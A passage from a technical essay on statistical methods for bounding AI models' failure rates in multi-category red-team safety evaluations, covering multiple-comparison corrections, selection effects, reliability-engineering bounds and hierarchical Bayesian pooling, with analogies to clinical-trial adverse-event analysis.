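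The same calculation shows why the developer can't apply the result to the ten clean categories alone. If the developer claimed a rate below 0.60% for whichever categories came out clean, and the true rates were 0.6%, at least one category would be clean in 45% of evaluations, and the claim would be false each time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the general point that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own error calculation. The worst-category bound has 95% confidence for the full list of categories, which the developer must fix before testing.

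The developer also gives up detail about individual categories. The bound of 1.54% applies to each of the ten clean categories, although their results look much better, and it does not identify the worst category. A lightly tested category can also raise the bound. If the developer had run only 100 prompts in one category and found no failures, that category's bound of about 3% would be the worst-category bound, even if the other eleven had been clean on thousands of prompts.

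### Proving safety and failing to find harm

All of these methods start from the hypothesis that the model is over the limit and require evidence against it. Many safety reports instead start from the hypothesis that there is no problem and state that testing found no significant evidence against it. Both approaches can use the same data and the same 5% significance level, but the second provides little evidence of safety if the test was small.

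The FDA's guidance notes that failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, since the sample may have been too small. A 2019 review, *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, gives the example of a clopidogrel trial in which 14 patients (16.7%) on the drug and 19 (21.8%) on a placebo had at least one adverse event, meaning any medical problem during the trial, whatever its cause. The trial's report concluded that there was no significant increase. But with 171 patients, the test had only a 13% chance of detecting a difference of the size seen, and the confidence interval ran from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of nearly 7. The same problem arises in toxicology, where *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays* (Hothorn, 2014) lists "proof of hazard vs. proof of safety" among the serious contradictions in the field's use of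 statistics.

Suppose one category has 500 prompts and a failure-rate limit of 1%. A developer testing for harm assumes that the rate is at most 1% and raises an alarm if the number of failures would be surprising under that assumption. At the 5% level, the alarm requires at least 10 failures. A developer testing for safety assumes that the rate is above 1% and declares the category within the limit only if the upper bound on the rate is at or below 1%, which allows at most one failure. With two to nine failures, both tests are inconclusive. A developer using the harm test would report no significant excess in such a category, even with nine failures and an observed rate of 1.8%. The framework of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues lets an evaluator return "unresolved", which would be the accurate verdict here.

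A correction for testing twelve categories has opposite effects in the two cases. The simplest correction divides the 5% by twelve, which leaves about 0.42% for each category:

| Decision about one category, with 500 prompts and a limit of 1% | At 5% | At 0.42% |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | 10 or more failures | 13 or more failures |
| Declare it within the limit | 0 or 1 failures | Not possible, even with no failures |

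In the harm test, the correction reduces false alarms but makes real problems easier to miss. If a category's true failure rate is 2%, twice the limit, the uncorrected test raises an alarm in about 54% of evaluations and the corrected test in only about 21%. The correction therefore makes it easier for a developer to announce that no category was significantly over the limit, and this effect grows as the developer adds categories.

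In the safety test, the correction protects people who rely on the result from false claims of safety. Suppose that all twelve categories have failure rates just over the 1% limit, and the developer issues a separate safety statement for each category that passes. Each category has about a 4% chance of passing the uncorrected test, so if the categories are independent, the developer makes at least one false statement in about 39% of evaluations. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the twelve categories brings this below 5%, but the developer then needs more than 500 prompts without a failure to declare a category safe. If the developer claims only that even the worst category is safe, and does so only when all twelve pass, the uncorrected test is already strict enough.

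### The dispute over adverse events

Trial statisticians disagree about whether to correct for multiple comparisons when they analyze adverse events. A trial usually has one or two primary endpoints but may record several hundred kinds of adverse event, most of which nobody named in advance. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that so many comparisons produce a lot of false alarms without a correction. With a standard correction, the trial is likely to miss real harms, especially because its sponsor chose the sample size to detect benefits.

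Under EMEA's 2002 guideline, a safety outcome that is part of what the sponsor sets out to prove should normally be treated the same way as a measure of benefit. If the sponsor runs a large number of tests to flag possible risks, correcting for the number of tests is "counterproductive". The guideline also gives p-values little weight for adverse effects, because a substantial difference is a reason for concern whether or not it is statistically significant. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (Benda, 2017) repeats the advice against correcting flags and adds that the regulator aims to show the absence of harm, which cannot be concluded from a lack of proof of harm.

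Other guidance is less definite. In *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024) report that there is no consensus. They read ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics, as saying that a correction is useful when researchers run tests, even though missing a harm is the greater worry. A working group of another international body listed some methods without clearly recommending any. The FDA's non-binding 2022 guidance extends its advice on multiple endpoints to safety outcomes that a sponsor assesses with hypothesis tests, but does not cover safety analyses outside the planned set of tests.

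In practice, many statisticians avoid formal tests. *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis* (Phillips and Cornelius, 2020) surveyed 64 people working on clinical trials in universities, public bodies and industry. About 80% said they typically compared adverse events between treatment groups by subjective judgment, while 33% used hypothesis tests. All the respondents wanted better guidance.

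Compromises between full correction and none include limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, and pooling information from related kinds of event. Haguinet and colleagues compared three methods with built-in corrections on data from two trials of a shingles vaccine, checking the alarms against the vaccine's known side effects. The most sensitive method found 80 true effects, but about 40% of its alarms were false. The most cautious found 38, and about 10% of its alarms were false. People choosing a correction therefore still have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find another real harm.

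Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the test is clear. *Multiplicity*, a report from a 2013 meeting of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, concluded that researchers need to consider corrections when they plan to make a formal statement about benefit or safety from hypothesis tests. When a test is used to find problems, an alarm is only a reason to look further. The case against correcting such tests is stronger in red-teaming than in drug trials. With twelve categories, uncorrected tests at the 5% level produce at most 0.6 false alarms per evaluation on average. The developer can check each alarm by running more prompts, while a missed problem could reach millions of users. Developers should therefore leave these tests uncorrected, and should not present the absence of alarms as a safety claim.

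## Bounding every category at once

Separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence that every category's failure rate is below its bound, so the developer has to compute each bound at a higher confidence level. With twelve categories, this nearly doubles the bound for a category with no observed failures.

### Bonferroni and Šidák

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of categories, K, and computes each bound at the smaller error level. It works because the chance that at least one bound is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

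P(at least one false bound) ≤ P(bound 1 false) + … + P(bound K false) ≤ K × 0.05/K = 0.05.

If two bounds are false in the same evaluation, the sum counts that evaluation twice, so it can overstate the chance that at least one bound is false but never understate it. This holds however the categories are related, even if they share jailbreaks and graders and their results are correlated, as long as each category's bound is valid.

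For a clean category, the bound now solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05/K, and the rule of three becomes

ln(K/0.05)/n.

With 12 categories, the numerator is 5.48 instead of 3.00. In the running example, the exact bound for each clean category rises from 0.60% to 1.09%. The bound rises from 0.95% to 1.52% for the category with one failure, and from 1.54% to 2.23% for the category with three failures. The developer can say with 95% confidence that all 12 of the higher bounds are true.

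| Categories | Multiplier, ln(K/0.05) | Exact bound with 500 clean prompts in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.60% |
| 12 | 5.48 | 1.09% |
| 50 | 6.91 | 1.37% |
| 300 | 8.70 | 1.72% |

The multiplier grows only with the logarithm of K, so doubling K adds 0.69 to it. Going from 12 categories to 300 raises the bound by less than 60%. If Anthropic treated each of its 16 policy areas in each of seven languages as a separate category, it would have 112 categories and a multiplier of 7.7.

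Having too few prompts in each category loosens the bounds more than having many categories does. The largest test suite that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a run with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of 0.14% on the overall failure rate. If those prompts were split evenly across 12 categories, each would have 175, and the simultaneous upper bound for each category would be 3.1%.

Šidák's correction is slightly less strict but assumes that the results in different categories are independent. The probability that all K bounds are true is then the product of their separate probabilities, so each bound needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/K). For 12 categories this is 99.573%, compared with 99.583% for Bonferroni. The bound for a clean category falls from 1.090% to 1.086%, about as much as it would with two more clean prompts.

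The independence assumption makes little difference. Šidák's bounds also keep their 95% joint confidence under common kinds of positive dependence, such as when a shared set of jailbreaks moves all the counts together. They can fall short of it when a low count in one category tends to come with a high count in another. Even in the worst case, in which no two bounds are ever false in the same evaluation, the chance that at least one bound is false is 12 × 0.427%, or 5.1%. The two methods differ so little that Bonferroni, which requires no assumption about dependence, is the better choice for a published claim.

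Both methods are somewhat conservative in practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated pass-or-fail evaluations and found that intervals with a nominal joint confidence of 95% all contained the true values in about 98% of runs. A third method, max-t, used the correlations in the data to produce intervals about a sixth narrower. But when there were real differences, its intervals all contained the true values in only 86% of runs on average, and in 3% under the worst conditions. Such a method is particularly poorly suited to red-team data, because if a category has no failures, the data can't show how its failures correlate with those in other categories.

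### Unequal shares and a fixed order

The developer can divide the 5% unequally among the categories. Bonferroni's argument holds for any division that adds up to 5%, provided the developer chooses it before testing. For example, chemical and biological weapons could get 1.5% each and the other ten categories 0.2% each. With 500 clean prompts in each category, the bound would be 0.84% for each of the two weapons categories and 1.24% for each of the other ten.

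This gives the most serious categories the lowest bounds, but those bounds are also the most likely to be false. A bound with a 1.5% share may be false in up to 1.5% of evaluations, compared with about 0.4% under equal division. A developer who wants to be especially sure about chemical weapons should give that category a smaller share and run more prompts to offset the higher bound.

Fixed-order testing, the ranked procedure from drug trials, is an extreme form of unequal division. The first category on the list gets the whole 5%, and each time a category passes, the 5% moves to the next one. In the earlier example, with a limit of 1%, the category with three failures was seventh, so the first six passed.

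The developer can also turn this result into simultaneous bounds. The first six categories get a bound of 1%, the seventh gets its ordinary 95% bound of 1.54%, and the last five get no bound. If all twelve categories pass, the developer can replace the 1% limit with the worst-category bound, which is 0.60% in the all-clean variant. But if testing stops early, each category that passed keeps a bound of 1%, whether it had one failure in 500 prompts or none in 50,000.

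### Why Holm's method gives better decisions than bounds

Holm's method reallocates unused shares of the error level without requiring the developer to rank the categories in advance. The developer sets a limit and first tests the category with the strongest evidence of being within it. That category passes if its bound at an error level of 5%/12 is at or below the limit. The next strongest is tested at 5%/11, the one after that at 5%/10, and so on until a category doesn't pass.

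With a limit of 1.2%, the ten categories with no failures all pass, since their bound is 1.09% even at the strictest level. Two categories remain, so Holm's method tests the one with a single failure at 2.5%. Its bound there is 1.11%, so it passes too. The category with three failures is tested at the full 5%, but its bound is 1.54%, so it doesn't pass. Holm's method therefore passes eleven categories, while Bonferroni passes only ten because its bound for the category with one failure is 1.52%.

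The extra decision doesn't weaken the guarantee. Suppose *m* categories are truly over the limit. When Holm's method first clears one of them, all *m* are still on the list, so the error level at that step is at most 5%/m. The chance that any of the *m* passes at this level is at most m × 5%/m, or 5%. Like Bonferroni's argument, this requires no assumption about dependence between categories.

A developer who publishes only a list of the categories that meet the limit should therefore prefer Holm's method to Bonferroni. Researchers already use Holm's method for yes-or-no comparisons of AI systems. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office tasks in simulated workspaces, applies it separately to several groups of tests, one of which contains 33 tests.

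The difficulty comes when the developer publishes bounds that match these decisions. Two groups of statisticians derived such bounds in 2008. In the example, they would give all eleven cleared categories a bound of exactly 1.2%, and the twelfth a bound of 1.54%. For the ten clean categories, 1.2% is worse than Bonferroni's 1.09%. Once a category is cleared, its share of the 5% goes toward clearing the others, which leaves none to support a claim that its rate is well below the limit. If all twelve categories pass, the bounds can go below the limit, but no lower than Bonferroni's.

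Brannath, Kluge and Scharpenberg (2024), in *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals for graphical test procedures*, consider such bounds of little use when some categories don't pass, because the bounds add nothing to the decision. They cite a draft European guideline that recommends "simple but conservative" intervals such as Bonferroni's. Their compromise lets a category keep part of its share to lower its bound and give the rest to other categories. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much it keeps. Near 0, the decisions are almost the same as in the original test. Higher values give more informative bounds but clear fewer categories.

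*Informative simultaneous confidence intervals in graphical group sequential test procedures* (Kluge and Brannath, 2026) extends the compromise to trials with interim analyses and reports a small loss of power. For a safety table with twelve categories, plain Bonferroni bounds are probably good enough. Readers can compare them with any limit they like, including one the developer never considered.

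### Reporting only the clean categories

A developer may want to publish bounds only for the clean categories. Uncorrected bounds are inadequate for this, because at least one of them was false in about 45% of evaluations in the earlier example with true rates of 0.6%. Statisticians disagree about what a correction for selection should achieve.

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) distinguishes two standards. Unconditional coverage limits the share of all evaluations in which the developer publishes a false bound. Conditional coverage requires a category's bound to be true in 95% of the evaluations in which that category was selected because of the results. The paper argues for the conditional standard.

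No useful bound can meet that standard for clean categories. A clean category always has zero failures, so the developer publishes the same bound each time. If the true failure rate is above that bound, the bound is wrong in every evaluation where the category is clean. Even a model that fails half the time has a tiny chance of a clean record, so only a bound of 100% works for every possible rate. The developer could avoid this problem by selecting categories with half the prompts and computing their bounds from the other half. If ten categories were selected and had no failures in the second half, the joint bound would be 2.1%, about twice the Bonferroni bound on the full data.

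Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, uses the unconditional standard for the same reason, citing a proof that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every selection rule. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) observes that any method with simultaneous coverage of the selected categories can also cover any other selection, without widening the bounds for the categories the two selections share. Under the unconditional standard, covering only the selected categories is therefore effectively the same goal as covering them all, so a developer gains nothing by leaving categories out.

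The developer should divide the 5% by the total number of categories, not by the number that turned out clean. In the running example, dividing by 10 instead of 12 only lowers the bound from 1.09% to 1.05%, but this shortcut can fail badly on other data. If all twelve true rates are 0.6%, exactly one category is clean in about 34% of evaluations. The developer then divides by one, which makes no correction, and publishes a bound of 0.597%, below the true rate of 0.6%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* warns against the shortcut for the same reason.

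### The largest rate among clean categories

That paper studies surveys in which each sampled site or patient shows some categories, such as bird species or mutations, and not others. Its goal is an upper bound on the largest true rate among the categories that never appeared. In red-teaming, these are the clean categories, and a bound on the largest of their failure rates covers all of them at once.

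The paper starts with the corrected rule of three, ln(M/α)/n, where M is the full number of categories and α is the error allowance. With M = 12 and n = 500 prompts per category, this gives 1.10%, slightly above the exact 1.09%. A refinement that also ignores the observed counts gives 1.10% again, because the two formulas differ only by an amount that shrinks as 1/n².

The second approach uses the counts to replace M with an effective number of categories. A category with observed rate *r* contributes (1 − r)^b to this number, and the paper suggests b = ln *n*. A species seen at half the sites of a 500-site survey contributes about 0.01, so it hardly affects the correction. This is reasonable because a species that common had almost no chance of going unseen.

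In the running example, *b* is 6.2, and the category with three failures still contributes 0.96. The effective number is 11.95, almost twelve. The formula also adds an allowance for estimating this number from data, which raises the bound to about 1.15%, worse than Bonferroni's. In the paper's simulations, with 100 to 10,000 categories, the method helped when most categories were common enough to appear.

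*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) takes a similar approach, correcting for the selected items and those that were "nearly selected". Here that would probably include all twelve categories, since a category with three failures in 500 prompts could easily have had none. But a suitable method could leave out a category where the model failed on a tenth of the prompts, while barely widening the bounds.

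The paper on unseen categories also gives a lower bound on what any method can achieve. Its worst case has *k* categories with the same failure rate, while the others fail on every prompt and so are never clean. The smallest constant that covers the clean categories in 95% of evaluations is then

1 − (1 − 0.95^(1/k))^(1/n),

which is exactly Šidák's bound for *k* categories. (The printed formula has α where it needs 1 − α. For twelve categories it would give 0.30%, half the bound for a single category.) Since a developer usually can't rule out that any of the twelve might be clean, *k* is 12 and the limit is 1.09%. A cleverer formula can't do much better than Bonferroni without further assumptions about the failure rates.

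Painsky's earlier method gives bounds that don't loosen as categories are added, but it requires each observation to fall into exactly one category. His example is a New Zealand report on 58 new cancer cases among Māori women under 30, in which only 37 of 75 cancer types appeared. Each case has one type, so the 75 probabilities add up to one and only a few types can be common. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses the same constraint to bound unseen answers from a language model, even when nobody has listed the possible answers in advance. In a red-team evaluation with separate prompts for each category, the failure rates don't have to add up to one, so a model could fail on 5% of the prompts in all twelve categories.

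### The same clean record under two rules

In the all-clean variant, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that every category is below 0.60% if its rule is to make that claim only when all twelve are clean. If its rule is instead to report whichever categories are clean, the bound rises to 1.09%, even though the prompts, responses and counts are identical.

The difference lies in what each rule would have produced on other data. Here, both rules use the uncorrected bound:

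| | Claim only if all 12 are clean | Report whichever are clean |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 clean | All 12 are below 0.60% | All 12 are below 0.60% |
| 10 clean | No claim | Those 10 are below 0.60% |
| 1 clean | No claim | That one is below 0.60% |
| Chance of a false claim if every true rate is 0.6% | Practically zero | About 45% |
| Highest possible chance of a false claim | 5% | About 46% |

A confidence level describes the procedure, so it also depends on the rows that didn't happen. The first rule is an intersection-union test, which keeps the chance of a false claim at or below 5%. The second rule allows up to twelve separate chances of a false claim. Using 1.09% instead of 0.60% brings its overall chance of a false claim below 5%.

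Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the first kind of rule in their method for AI agents. If the agent succeeds at any step of the dangerous task, the evaluator must "certify nothing". *CIVeX* (2026) uses the same distinction to decide whether an agent may act when several causal models of the action's effects are plausible. The action goes ahead only if its estimated benefit passes a 95% test under every model, and this requirement makes a correction unnecessary. If passing under any one model were enough, the method would have to divide the error allowance by the number of models.

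Many people find it odd that the strength of a claim should depend on results nobody saw. A Bayesian analysis avoids this, because the posterior depends only on the observed record and the prior. But it doesn't necessarily support the stronger claim. With independent uniform priors for the twelve failure rates and an all-clean record, each rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.60%, but the probability that all twelve are is only 54%. Raising that joint probability to 95% again requires a bound of about 1.09%. A prior in which the rates tend to be low together, because the same safety training affects them all, would give a higher joint probability.

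Which rule a developer is following depends on what it would have published if some categories had failed. A company that planned to claim safety only after a perfect record, but would have advertised ten clean categories out of twelve, was following the second rule. To use the 0.60% bound, a developer should commit in writing before testing, either to the first rule or to publishing the worst-category bound whatever the results. Without such a commitment, readers should use the 1.09% bound.

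## Bounding the total and average failure rate

A developer who commits to claiming safety only if all twelve categories are clean can claim that the sum of the twelve failure rates, not just the worst rate, is below 0.60%, with the same prompts and the same 95% confidence. This sum, the total rate, is the expected number of failures when the model gets one prompt from each category.

### Three expected failures in the whole evaluation

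If all the prompts are independent, the probability of a clean record in every category is the product of the separate probabilities. Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p),

(1 − p₁)^500 × … × (1 − p₁₂)^500 ≤ e^(−500 × (p₁ + … + p₁₂)).

The right-hand side drops below 5% once the total rate exceeds 2.996/500, or 0.599%. A model above that total passes fewer than 5% of evaluations, and the developer makes no claim about a model that doesn't pass. So the rule of three applies to the total as it does to a single category, with *n* as the number of prompts per category. Dividing the bound on the total by the 12 categories gives a bound of 0.05% on the equal-weight average, the same as for 6,000 prompts with no failures in a single category.

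Adding up separate bounds gives a much looser result. Twelve Bonferroni bounds of 1.09% add up to 13.1%, because the sum allows every category to be at its limit at once. A model with all twelve categories at their limits would average 65 failures in 6,000 prompts, so seeing none practically rules it out.

Unlike the worst-category bound, this result requires independence between categories. Suppose the developer wraps the same 500 jailbreaks around a request from each category, and each jailbreak works either in all twelve categories or in none. The 6,000 prompts then provide only as much information as 500. A model that fails 0.6% of the time in every category would show no failures in about 5% of evaluations, although its total failure rate is 7.2%.

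For unequal numbers of prompts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a general form. If the developer tests category *i* with nᵢ prompts and finds no failures anywhere, it can claim that

n₁u₁ + … + n₁₂u₁₂ ≤ ln(1/α), where uᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ).

When pᵢ is small, uᵢ is almost equal to it. At 95% confidence, the inequality then means that the model would average at most three failures over the whole evaluation. The probability of a clean record is exactly e raised to minus the left-hand side, so it is below 5% if the true rates violate the inequality. The developer makes the claim only after a clean record, so the chance of making a false claim is also below 5%. The method was designed for the steps of a dangerous task, but this part of the argument uses only the probability of a clean record, so it applies equally to hazard categories.

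The three expected failures could be distributed among the categories in any way. If all three are in one category with 500 prompts, its failure rate is 0.6%. If they are spread evenly over twelve such categories, each has a failure rate of 0.05%. The total of the failure rates is highest when all three failures are in the category with the fewest prompts. Suppose eleven categories have 1,000 prompts each, the twelfth has 100, and no prompt produced a failure. The bound on the total is 2.95%, the same as if the developer had run only the 100 prompts in the twelfth category. If the same 11,100 prompts were divided equally, the bound would be 0.32%.

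The 95% confidence applies to each claim that follows from the inequality and to all such claims together. If the test finds no failures, the developer can publish bounds on the total, the worst category and the sum for the weapons categories without a further correction, even if nobody thought of the last bound until after the test.

### The same problem in reliability engineering

In engineering, a series system is a machine that fails if any of its parts fails. Engineers often have tests of the parts but few or none of the whole machine, and they want a lower limit on the probability that it works. For the twelve categories, the corresponding quantity is the probability that a model responds to one prompt from each category without a failure. When failure rates are small, this probability is close to one minus the total failure rate.

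*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an example of a system with two parts, one of which passes all six of its tests and the other all eight. Multiplying the Bonferroni limits for the parts gives a 90% lower limit of 41.7% on the system's reliability. The best limit for a ranking that puts this result first is 68.1%, which is exactly the limit for a single part that passes all six of its tests.

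That second limit comes from a method that Buehler introduced in 1957 for the product of two small probabilities, such as the chance that a part and its backup both fail. Many reasonable solutions existed, but he showed that only one remained once he fixed a set of inequalities between the limits and required the shortest intervals. To bound the total failure rate with this method, the evaluator ranks every possible test result from best to worst before the test. Afterward, the evaluator finds all combinations of category failure rates that would have more than a 5% chance of producing a result at least as good as the observed one. The upper bound is the highest total among those combinations.

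The bound can be too low only if the true combination is missing from that set. This happens when the observed result ranks so high that the model had at most a 5% chance of doing at least as well, so the bound is too low in at most 5% of evaluations.

When every category has the same number of prompts, it is natural to rank results by the total number of failures. The main data set has four failures in 6,000 prompts, with 500 prompts in each category. The multiplier for four failures is 9.15, so the bound is 9.15/500 = 1.83% on the total rate and 0.15% on the average.

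| 95% upper bound | All-clean variant | Main data set |
|---|---|---|
| Worst category | 0.60% | 1.54% |
| Total, from the overall count | 0.60% | 1.83% |
| Total, by adding Bonferroni bounds | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| Equal-weight average, from the overall count | 0.05% | 0.15% |

The data can be treated as four failures in 6,000 even if the twelve categories have different failure rates. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) proves that the Clopper-Pearson upper bound remains valid for the average of different rates at the usual confidence levels, except when all but one of the trials fail. For a given average well above the observed rate, a low count is most likely when every prompt has the same failure rate, so assuming equal rates is cautious. Mattner and Tasto list several published papers that wrongly extend the validity result to lower bounds,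 though at 95% confidence the actual coverage only falls to about 94.9%. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives a compact formula that works at every confidence level.

In the all-clean variant, this ranking gives the same 0.60% bound as the rule of claiming nothing after a failure. A developer who commits to the ranking instead therefore gets an equally tight bound if there are no failures, and still gets a bound if there are some. No single category's rate can exceed the total, so 1.83% is also an upper bound for each category in the main data set. That is lower than Bonferroni's 2.23% for the category with three failures, but higher than its 1.09% for the clean ones.

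### The Lindstrom-Madden rule

Buehler's method becomes hard to compute when there are many parts with different numbers of tests, so engineers have long used a shortcut, the Lindstrom-Madden rule. *Calculation of Lower Confidence Bounds on System Reliability* (Michalowicz, 1984) describes it for the US Army, which could test only a few of its most expensive weapons. The engineer multiplies the parts' observed success rates to get an overall rate, then takes the smallest number of tests run on any part and calculates how many failures in that number of tests would give the same rate. The engineer then uses the single-part bound for that many failures as the bound for the whole system. In the paper's example, three parts have 25, 50 and 63 tests and a combined success rate of 96%, which is equivalent to one failure in 25 tests. The 90% lower confidence limit on the system's success rate is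 therefore 85.3%.

For the main data set, the observed success rates multiply to 99.2%, equivalent to 3.99 failures in 500 prompts. This gives a bound of 1.82% on the chance of at least one failure in a round of twelve prompts, almost the same as the bound on the total. If one of the clean categories had only 100 prompts, the observed rates would be unchanged, but the rule would give 0.80 failures in 100 prompts and a bound of about 4.3%.

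Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, show that the rule is conservative for several common rankings if the parts are independent, and exact when the equivalent number of failures is a whole number. In their example, three parts are tested 10, 12 and 30 times, and all three failures are in the second part. The rule's 90% lower limit on reliability is 50.0%, and the exact Buehler limit is between 50.0% and 52.5%.

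A developer could instead use a computer to search for the exact limit, which is set by the worst combination of rates still compatible with the data. Li warns against stopping this search too early, because the worst combination found so far may not be the worst overall. In his two-part example, a search that stopped at reliabilities of 85% for both parts would give a limit of 72.3% instead of 68.1%. With that error, the nominal 90% procedure would be right in at most 88.7% of evaluations for some systems. Li's algorithm avoids this by keeping a proven limit on how bad the unexplored combinations could be.

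### Why the ranking must come first

Different rankings give different bounds from the same data. A developer could rank results by the total number of failures, by the number of categories with a failure, or by a count that gives weapons failures more weight. For any one ranking, Buehler's bound is the best valid bound that respects it, but no ranking is best for every result. *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* (Learned-Miller and Bissias, 2025) proves this for the related problem of bounding an average from a sample with a known set of possible values. Whenever the sample has at least two observations and the values are not all the same, at least two valid bounds exist that no other valid bound improves on everywhere.

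If a developer computes the bound under several rankings and publishes the lowest, the published bound can be false more often. With two rankings, it could be false in up to 10% of evaluations. A developer who could choose any ranking after the test could always put the observed result first, and the calculation would then include only the probability of that exact result. For the main data set, this would lower the bound on the total from 1.83% to about 1.27%.

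On some other results, the procedure rejects every possible combination of failure rates, including the true one. This happens if three categories have one failure each and the other nine have none. That exact result is most likely when the failure rates are 1 in 500 for the three categories and zero for the rest, and even then its probability is only 4.99%. Learned-Miller and Bissias point out a milder form of this problem in a 1977 method. That method chooses a set of outcomes separately for each observed sample, so Buehler's guarantee does not directly apply to it.

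### Averages weighted by usage or severity

An equal-weight average assumes that users ask about every hazard equally often. To estimate how often a model will give harmful replies in practice, a developer would weight each category by its share of requests. If no test prompt produces a harmful reply, the bound on the weighted average is three times the largest ratio of a category's weight to its number of prompts. If self-harm accounts for 40% of requests and has 500 prompts, the bound is 0.4 × 0.60% = 0.24%, nearly five times the equal-weight bound. It would have been 0.05%, the same as the equal-weight bound, if the developer had distributed the 6,000 prompts in proportion to usage.

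If testing finds failures, the developer can bound the weighted average by multiplying the bound on the total by the largest weight, since the weighted average can't exceed the largest weight times the total. Here this gives 0.4 × 1.83% = 0.73%. A ranking designed for particular weights may give a lower bound, but such calculations are easy to get wrong. Harris and Soms checked eight values from an earlier table of 90% limits for weighted sums and found that three were too low, including one of 5.24 when the correct limit had to be above 5.56. *Closed-form fiducial confidence intervals for some functions of independent binomial parameters* (Krishnamoorthy, Lee and Zhang, 2014) gives formulas that need only the percentiles of beta distributions, but these are approximations without a guaranteed confidence level.

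Weighting categories by usage can hide a high failure rate in a rare but very dangerous category. Suppose one harmful request in 10,000 is about chemical weapons, and a model helps with 20% of these but never fails in any other category. Its usage-weighted failure rate is 0.002%. Another model that fails on 0.01% of requests in every category has a rate five times as high, although it is 2,000 times less likely to help with a chemical-weapons request. Testing on a random sample of real harmful requests has the same weakness. The first model would handle 6,000 such requests without a failure about 89% of the time, usually because the sample contained no chemical-weapons requests. It would fail about 100 times if tested on 500 chemical-weapons prompts.

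Severity weights can correct this, for example by counting a chemical-weapons failure as 1,000 times as bad as a missing disclaimer, but people will disagree about the weights. If the tests found no failures, readers can apply their own, because the inequality for the three expected failures covers every choice of weights at once. They can't do this if the developer publishes only one weighted average. No average, weighted or not, measures the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

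### Letting categories inform one another

All the bounds so far treat the twelve failure rates as unrelated. This seems wasteful, since the same safety training affects all of them, and a model that refuses 5,500 harmful requests in eleven categories will probably refuse most requests in the twelfth. A hierarchical Bayesian model builds this expectation into the calculation. In its common form,

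xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

In the first line, the number of failures xᵢ depends on the category's own failure rate. In the second, the rates are converted to log-odds, which can take any value, and are drawn from a shared bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The analyst chooses priors for μ and τ, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate them together with all twelve rates. As *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* explains for a trial in children that draws on adult data, τ controls how much the groups influence each other. At τ = 0 the groups share a single rate, and as τ grows without limit, the analysis becomes separate for each group.

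A simplified version shows the effect on the main data set. It fixes the shared distribution as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1,499 instead of estimating it. This distribution's average is 1 in 1,500, the same as the observed overall rate, and it has about as much weight as 1,500 extra prompts in each category. For each category, the table gives the upper bound that the failure rate falls below with 95% probability. The columns for no pooling and complete pooling use uniform priors.

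| Failures in the category | No pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.94% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 1.54% | 0.39% | 0.15% |

Partial pooling reduces all the limits by about three quarters. For the category with three failures, it gives a limit of 0.39%, which is below the observed failure rate of 0.6%.

Medical statisticians use such models for adverse events. A 2020 review, *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, credits Berry and Berry with the first one, published in 2004. It has three levels, so the estimate for an event such as nausea can draw on data from other events in the same body system and, more weakly, from events in other systems. It outputs the probability that the drug changes the rate of each event, and the analyst flags events whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. de Abreu Nunes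 and colleagues describe a later version that lets the analyst accept more false alarms to miss fewer severe events.

AI evaluators have begun to use hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The framework is designed for evaluations with nested structure, such as repeated runs of tasks grouped into domains, where each run may be too expensive to repeat many times. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with simpler methods. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount and kind of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This work supports using hierarchical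 models to estimate performance, but it doesn't show that they give reliable upper limits on failures that never occurred during an evaluation.

### Whether pooling is safe for rare failures

The first difficulty is that a clean record contains very little information about τ. If every failure rate is close to zero, the model will probably pass all 6,000 prompts whether the rates are identical or differ a hundredfold. The amount of pooling then depends mostly on the prior, and the data can't determine which prior is right. With complete pooling and a uniform prior, an all-clean record gives a 95% probability that all twelve rates are below 0.05%. With separate uniform priors, the limit is 1.09%, about 22 times as high.

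Some standard priors don't work when testing finds no failures. *Power gains* uses a flat prior for μ, which treats all values from minus to plus infinity as equally plausible. This is harmless when the data include some failures. With no failures, lower values of μ always fit the data better, so the posterior has no finite total and the 95% limit doesn't exist.

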